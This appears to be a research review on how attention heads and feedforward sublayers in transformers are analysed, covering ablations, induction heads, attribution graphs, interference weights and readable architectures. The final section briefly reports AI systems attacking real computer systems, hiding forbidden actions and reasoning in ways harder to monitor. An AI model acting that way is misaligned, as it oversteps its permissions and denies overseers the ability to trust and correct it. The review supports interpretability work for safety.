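| 6 | 4.91 | 6.52 |
| 12 | 2.60 | 7.03 |
| 16 | 1.44 | 6.09 |
| 20 | 1.81 | 4.82 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 4.77 |

The prediction after "recognition" is fairly close to normal when attention stops at layer 12, but the prediction after "symbolic" doesn't get that close until attention stops at about layer 20. Neither approaches its normal value steadily. Predictions with similar entropy can also differ. When attention stops at layer 2, the entropy after "symbolic" is 5.10, not far from normal, but the top token leads the next by 2.77 logits instead of the normal 0.13.

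The researchers also removed each kind of sublayer at all positions, including the last, and checked what happened to the token that the intact model ranked first. These are its new ranks for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when":

| Removed from layer | Without attention | Without feedforward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 1 | 7 | 29 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
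| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

Keeping only the first feedforward sublayer raises the token from 29,138th place to 29th. Pythia runs its attention and feedforward sublayers in parallel, so that sublayer receives only the current token. This is why Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding.

Nishikawa and colleagues interpret their results as two phases, in which attention first integrates the context and steers the model towards an output, and feedforward sublayers then refine and stabilize that output. The ranks for this prompt fit that account poorly. Removing feedforward sublayers does much more harm than removing attention when the removal starts in the first few layers, but slightly less when it starts between layers 10 and 16. The entropy fits better, since removing feedforward sublayers from layer 12 onward changes it by 5.03 nats,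 compared with 0.56 for removing attention. In this example, the later feedforward sublayers affect the model's confidence more than its choice of the top token.

The study reports detailed results for only two prompts in one small model. It sets no threshold for when a prediction counts as unchanged, and it doesn't compare removing outputs with mean ablation or freezing. The researchers also warn that removal may put the model in states it never reaches in normal use.

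### Does attention come first and refinement later?

Part of the trend comes from the design of these experiments, because starting at a later layer removes fewer attention sublayers. In a 24-layer model, starting at layer 20 removes four and starting at layer 2 removes 22, so the effect would tend to shrink with later starting points even if every sublayer mattered equally. The sharp changes that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz saw on questions about capitals, and the experiments that remove one layer at a time, are better evidence of two phases than a gradual decline is.

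Redundancy could explain some of the rest. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections let training build many short paths through a model, so losing one leaves others intact. Later sublayers can also compensate for lost attention outputs, as the self-repair experiments showed. A late attention sublayer could therefore have a function and still seem unnecessary when removed.

Redundancy less easily explains why models tolerate losing attention better than losing feedforward sublayers. It would have to protect them much better against the first loss than the second, and none of these studies tests whether it does. Redundancy also doesn't explain why models can do without attention in late layers when naming a capital but not when adding small numbers. A simpler explanation is that attention is no longer needed once it has delivered the information a task requires, and that this happens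 at different depths for different tasks.

Attention still matters in late layers. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small is in the second-to-last layer, and the attention sublayers that extract an answer about a person or place are mostly in the upper half of the models studied. "Attention first, refinement later" therefore reasonably describes the average behaviour of several language models, but not every token or task. It also understates the importance of the early feedforward sublayers, which were the most damaging to remove in Pythia-410M.

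### What a small model learns first

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) followed two kinds of learning in a two-layer model. They generated 256-character texts in which most characters followed the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare. But in each text, a few trigger characters always had the same successor, chosen anew for that text. If "a" was a trigger and "q" its successor, the model could learn this only from an earlier "aq" in the same text.

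A standard two-layer transformer predicted these successors with more than 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every text. A one-layer model reached about 55%. The two-layer model had formed an induction head.

To see the order of learning, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model by freezing the embeddings and several other matrices at random values and using a single linear feedforward sublayer after the second attention sublayer. The feedforward sublayer learned the general letter pairs quickly, while the induction head took longer. This matches Chen and colleagues' later analysis of why feedforward sublayers learn common word pairs first.

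Within the induction circuit, the matrices learned in roughly the reverse of the order in which the model uses them:

1. The output matrix of the second head learned to turn each character it reads into a vote for that character. This works even when attention is spread evenly, because the correct successor is always somewhere in the text, while other characters are no more common than usual.
2. The second head's key matrix then learned to attend to the position after an earlier trigger. Attending there helps only once the head can copy what it finds.
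3. The first head's key matrix learned to attend to the previous token.

When the researchers froze the output matrix for the first 300 training steps, the key matrices learned nothing until they unfroze it. They also proved that three gradient steps in this order can produce an induction head in a simplified setting.

The order of learning depends partly on the data, since the induction head formed more slowly when triggers were fewer or rarer. The division between the sublayers also became less clear later in training, when the feedforward sublayer may have started to use signals from the induction head. Because the simplified model had only one feedforward sublayer, placed at the end, that sublayer's role as a table of letter pairs was partly the researchers' choice.

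### Changes of role in a 7-billion-parameter model

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads and 32 feedforward sublayers, during training. They compared 40 snapshots, taken between 20 and 838 billion training tokens, with the final model, trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens. For 160 facts, such as a country's capital or a film's director, they traced each predicted token back through the model and kept only the parts whose contribution exceeded a threshold.

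They then sorted heads by where each contributed. General heads contributed across whole sentences, entity heads mainly to subjects and answers, relation heads to answers of one type, and fact heads only to particular answers. They classified heads that met none of these criteria as inactive.

| Heads | At 20 billion tokens | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation | 8 | 78 |
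| Fact | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The model started with mostly general heads and added specialized ones later, but even at the end of training, nearly 60% of its heads were inactive on these facts. General heads were stable, with a 95% chance of keeping their role from one snapshot to the next. Fact heads had a 48% chance of keeping theirs and a 29% chance of becoming inactive. This agrees with the finding in Pythia that individual heads can change roles while the overall procedure stays the same.

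Of the heads that were fact heads in the last intermediate snapshot or the final model, only about 20% were fact heads in both. But the two are almost 2 trillion training tokens apart, so we can infer little from this about how fast roles change near the end of training.

Feedforward sublayers seemed much steadier. All 32 contributed throughout, and most kept a general role. Many shifted to relation-specific roles around 150 billion tokens, when accuracy passed 80%, but those that specialized usually returned to a general role later.

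Hakimi and colleagues suggest that feedforward sublayers may form a stable backbone while attention heads adapt, but they point out that their method favours this result. A feedforward sublayer contains thousands of neurons, and one that large will probably contribute to almost every token even if its neurons change roles. The researchers also used a much higher threshold for feedforward sublayers (0.9) than for heads (0.1). A fair test would compare heads with individual neurons or small groups of them, but they lacked the computing resources for this.

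The checkpoints of MAP-Neo-7B show a different kind of change. Its feedforward sublayers altered the residual stream more and more as training went on, while attention changed much less. The two results are compatible because a sublayer can contribute to the same tokens throughout training while its effect on each one grows.

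## Can heads and feedforward sublayers be joined in one account?

Every head and feedforward sublayer reads what earlier parts of the model have written, so separate descriptions leave out much of what determines each part's behaviour. Because the residual stream is a sum, the connections are easy to write down. Leaving out normalisation and biases, a neuron that responds to direction k receives

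input = embedding · k + Σ (head output · k) + Σ (feedforward output · k)

with one term for each earlier head and feedforward sublayer. An attention score has one term for every pair of earlier parts. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, the 132 earlier heads, 11 feedforward sublayers and the embedding make 20,736 pairs. Researchers have to find the few terms that matter and work out what they mean.

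### Heads that trigger particular neurons

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) connected heads with what they call next-token neurons, each of which promotes one particular token. To find these neurons in GPT-2 Large, they compared each neuron's output weights with every token's embedding and kept the 40 best matches in each of the last five layers. For each neuron, they then took the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most strongly. On each prompt, they calculated the head output · k term for every earlier head and counted a head as active if its term was more than two standard deviations above the average.

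One neuron promotes the word "as". A certain attention head helps to activate it in phrases such as "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". A neuron that promotes "number" has two such heads, one for rankings ("debuted at number one") and one for identification ("passport number"). The neuron's output weights show which word it promotes, and the heads that help activate it show in which contexts. A head can therefore help predict a word that it hasn't copied from the text, by detecting a context and helping to activate a neuron that promotes the word.

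Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then use the description to predict the head's activity on ten new prompts. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, only slightly better than the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing. Some descriptions failed because GPT-4 didn't recognize heads that respond to repeated phrases. When the researchers set a head's output to zero, the token's probability fell more on prompts where the head had been active, but the drop was small, possibly because other heads respond to the same contexts or compensate for the loss. The prompts cover only the neurons' strongest activations, so the heads may matter less at ordinary activation levels.

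### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace a whole prediction instead of one head and one neuron. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. Each link measures how much one node adds to another. They studied an 18-layer model and Claude Haiku 3.5, and built each graph as follows:

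1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the feedforward sublayers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's feedforward sublayer and of every later one.
2. For the chosen prompt, they measure the difference between each real feedforward output and the transcoder's version. They add this difference back as an error node, so the final logits match the original model's exactly.
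3. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. Heads still move information, but now in fixed proportions.
4. They calculate the links. With these parts frozen, the input to a feature t is a sum over earlier nodes s, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ adds up every path from s to t through residual connections and OV circuits:

   inputₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

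5. They remove the nodes and links that contribute least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. They then group similar features by hand.
6. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

The second step matters because the transcoder is an imperfect substitute. Without the corrections, the best transcoder for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher.

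### From a city to a capital

The two-step question that Arora and colleagues studied with neurons shows how the links work. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Using invented numbers, say a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 at the word "Dallas". A head at the last token puts half its attention on that word, and its OV circuit turns each unit of the "Dallas" feature into 2 units of input to a "Texas" feature. The weight between the two features is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the link is the activation times this weight, 4 × 1 = 4.

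| Target | Source | Activation | Weight | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | "Dallas" | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| "Texas" | "state" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "say Austin" | "Texas" | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| "say Austin" | "capital" | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "say Austin" | "Dallas" | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "say Austin" | Error | – | – | 0.8 |

The "Texas" feature receives an input of 5, which becomes its activation if its threshold is below 5. "Say Austin" also receives 5, mostly from "Texas" and "capital", with a small amount directly from "Dallas". According to the graph, switching off "Texas" would reduce the input of "say Austin" from 5 to 3. A researcher can test this prediction in the original model.

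Real graphs have many more nodes, but some have a similarly clear structure. One shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Heads carry information about each word to the end of the prompt, where feedforward features promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. Those features then activate others that promote "DAG". When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for one word, the features for its initial weakened, as expected from the graph.

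Their graph for a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport resembles the additive account of factual recall in Pythia. One path leads from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another leads from the name to basketball. Suppressing the features on either path greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had less effect on the features on the other path. The name also contributes through attention heads without activating any further features.

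For 36 + 59, Claude Haiku 3.5 uses separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place but kept the tens digit. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92. The graph therefore describes the separation between the paths better than it describes the exact calculation.

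The addition graph also contains features that act like entries in an addition table, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. Attention can bring both numbers to the same position, but a feature that reads them there receives a sum of two separate contributions, f(x) + g(y). Then

(f(1) + g(4)) + (f(2) + g(3)) = (f(1) + g(3)) + (f(2) + g(4))

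A feature for "the sum is 5" should respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left must be positive when measured from the feature's threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A second step can remove these errors. The rule doesn't apply to gated neurons, such as the addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, because they multiply their two readings.

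### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the head in the Dallas example put 0.5 of its attention on "Dallas". If the weight had been 0.1, the link to "Texas" would have been 0.8 instead of 4, and the total input to "Texas" would have been 1.8, which might not have activated it. In the acronym graph, the word "National" seems to have almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend. QK attribution can partly explain why heads attend where they do.

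The tests in the sixth step have the same limitation, because the researchers also froze the attention patterns during their interventions. If changing a feature would normally change where a head attends, neither the graph nor the test would show it. For each test of the acronym graph, the researchers chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output, so those effects may be larger than those of a typical intervention.

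Error nodes have no incoming links, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the tokens.

The cross-layer design gets part of this advantage by simplifying the computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders show a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features activate more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with features in the first layer that write to many later ones. The graph is easier to read, but it does not show a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original model contains this loop, the graph describes a different mechanism that gives the same result.

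Ameisen and colleagues measured such differences by making the same change in the original model and in the version used to build the graph. The two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Individual links were more reliable. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. An attribution graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses about one prompt, but each important link still needs to be tested separately.

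### Weights that interfere

A description that covers every prompt has to come from the weights. The part of a link between two features that stays the same on every prompt is called a virtual weight, and it is the dot product of what the first feature writes and what the second reads. But features share a crowded residual stream, so unrelated features can have large virtual weights. If one feature writes along (1, 0) and another reads along (0.6, 0.8), the virtual weight is 0.6, even if the two are never active in the same text. Ameisen and colleagues found many such connections among the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games.

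An interference weight is a connection of this kind that has no effect on the model's predictions or makes them worse. In an earlier note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers suggested that it may be possible to explain a model's mechanisms fully only if researchers can ignore these weights.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with four heads and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the feedforward sublayer with a transcoder and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, including those that pass through the heads. This produced 331 million virtual weights, which they scored in two ways.

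A weight's effectiveness measures how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that adds to one token's logit, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability of the token. Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.125, nearly 280 times as much. A large weight therefore hardly matters if other parts of the model make its token very unlikely.

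Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. With s equal to 1, removing it changes the loss on a single prediction by

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ)) + w if the token is correct

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ)) if it is not

For a positive w, the logarithm is negative. If the token is never correct, removing the weight always lowers the loss, so the weight is harmful.

After the capitalized fragment "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from the last token, "IN", to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top results and "E" rose to second place.

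The same example shows why the sublayers need to be explained together. The direct path from the current token and its position scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the feedforward sublayer scores "ATION" highest. All three also give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds their scores.

A second example is a feature that responds to line breaks in repeated lines of program code. Position in the text has little net effect on this feature, even though its largest positive direct weights come from position. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The most effective direct weights are negative and come from spaces and similar tokens. Attention brings in evidence that the text is code at both line breaks and spaces, and the negative weights keep the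 feature off at spaces. Someone who studied only the direct weights or only attention would misunderstand what the feature responds to.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million of the 331 million weights, for a one-layer model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so removing every unhelpful weight would still leave a great many. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

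They conclude that interference is only part of the problem and that a better choice of units might need far fewer weights. For example, features for whole languages or parts of speech could replace long lists of connections between individual tokens. Their model was trained on only about 98 million tokens and was still improving when training stopped, so a fully trained model might have a different share of harmful weights. Measuring how helpful every weight was would have taken too much computation, even for a model this small.

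### Models built to be readable

Researchers can train a simpler model rather than analyze one that is already trained. Turner and colleagues summarize work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero and then isolated a small circuit for each of several tasks. Models with fewer connections were easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models balanced interpretability and capability better. Drori repeated the approach and found that a circuit can be small and easy to understand without matching what the model computes, so small circuits still need causal tests.

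Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, keeps the weights dense and changes the operations. Each ordinary feedforward unit combines two values between 0 and 1, which represent how strongly the properties A and B are present:

A and B = a × b

A but not B = a × (1 − b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the results are 0.72 and 0.18. A third kind of unit keeps a fading record of the preceding text, so in this design some information moves between positions without going through attention.

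In attention, Oskin applies a sigmoid to the value vectors, so that each entry lies between 0 and 1 and can act as a detector for one property. Extra training pressures make the detectors respond rarely and decisively. Oskin leaves the output matrix unrestricted. In an earlier attempt, Oskin tied each head's output to the vocabulary so that people could read it directly as tokens, but the heads learned to write the same vector regardless of the text, because promoting common words was the easiest way to reduce the loss.

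Oskin tested five attention designs in models with 125 million parameters. Between 44% and 62% of the value entries became clear, selective detectors, and the share was 70% to 95% in the deepest layers. A separate model combined readable attention with the new feedforward sublayers. Its feedforward units performed named operations at every depth, but the value entries in its early attention layers became constant and so detected nothing.

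The combined model completes "it was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", and Oskin traces this to a detector for superlatives combined with one for negation. In a conventional model, the feedforward neurons could already be interpreted in a similar way, with one neuron for superlatives and another for negative words. The attention heads could not, and they ranked "worst" below 44,000th place. Most of the possible gain in interpretability is therefore in attention, which makes the loss of readable values in the early layers more serious.

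Even when a unit's operation can be named, as in "A and B", either of the signals it combines may still be polysemantic, and Oskin found some that were. The design also leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so it doesn't help explain why a head attends where it does.

On tests of word prediction, grammar and elementary science, the models performed about as well as a conventional one, except that a design that applies the sigmoid in every head had higher perplexity on the word-prediction test. Some mixtures of restricted and ordinary heads failed to train. Each result comes from a single training run at one small size, so it isn't known whether the results would hold for larger models.

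### Anthropic's change of priorities

Two of the groups that did much of this work have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, using experiments to measure its progress.

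Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that this goal had changed substantially over the previous year. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

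The first reasons Lindsey gives are about urgency. They do not show that full decomposition is impossible, and some researchers, including Cammarata, have become more optimistic about understanding networks in detail.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what models do. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will need tools that read a model's activations during training and use.

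Lindsey also points to cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what a model represented internally when it acted and which parts of the context influenced it. Anthropic's team has recently spent much of its effort on such investigations.
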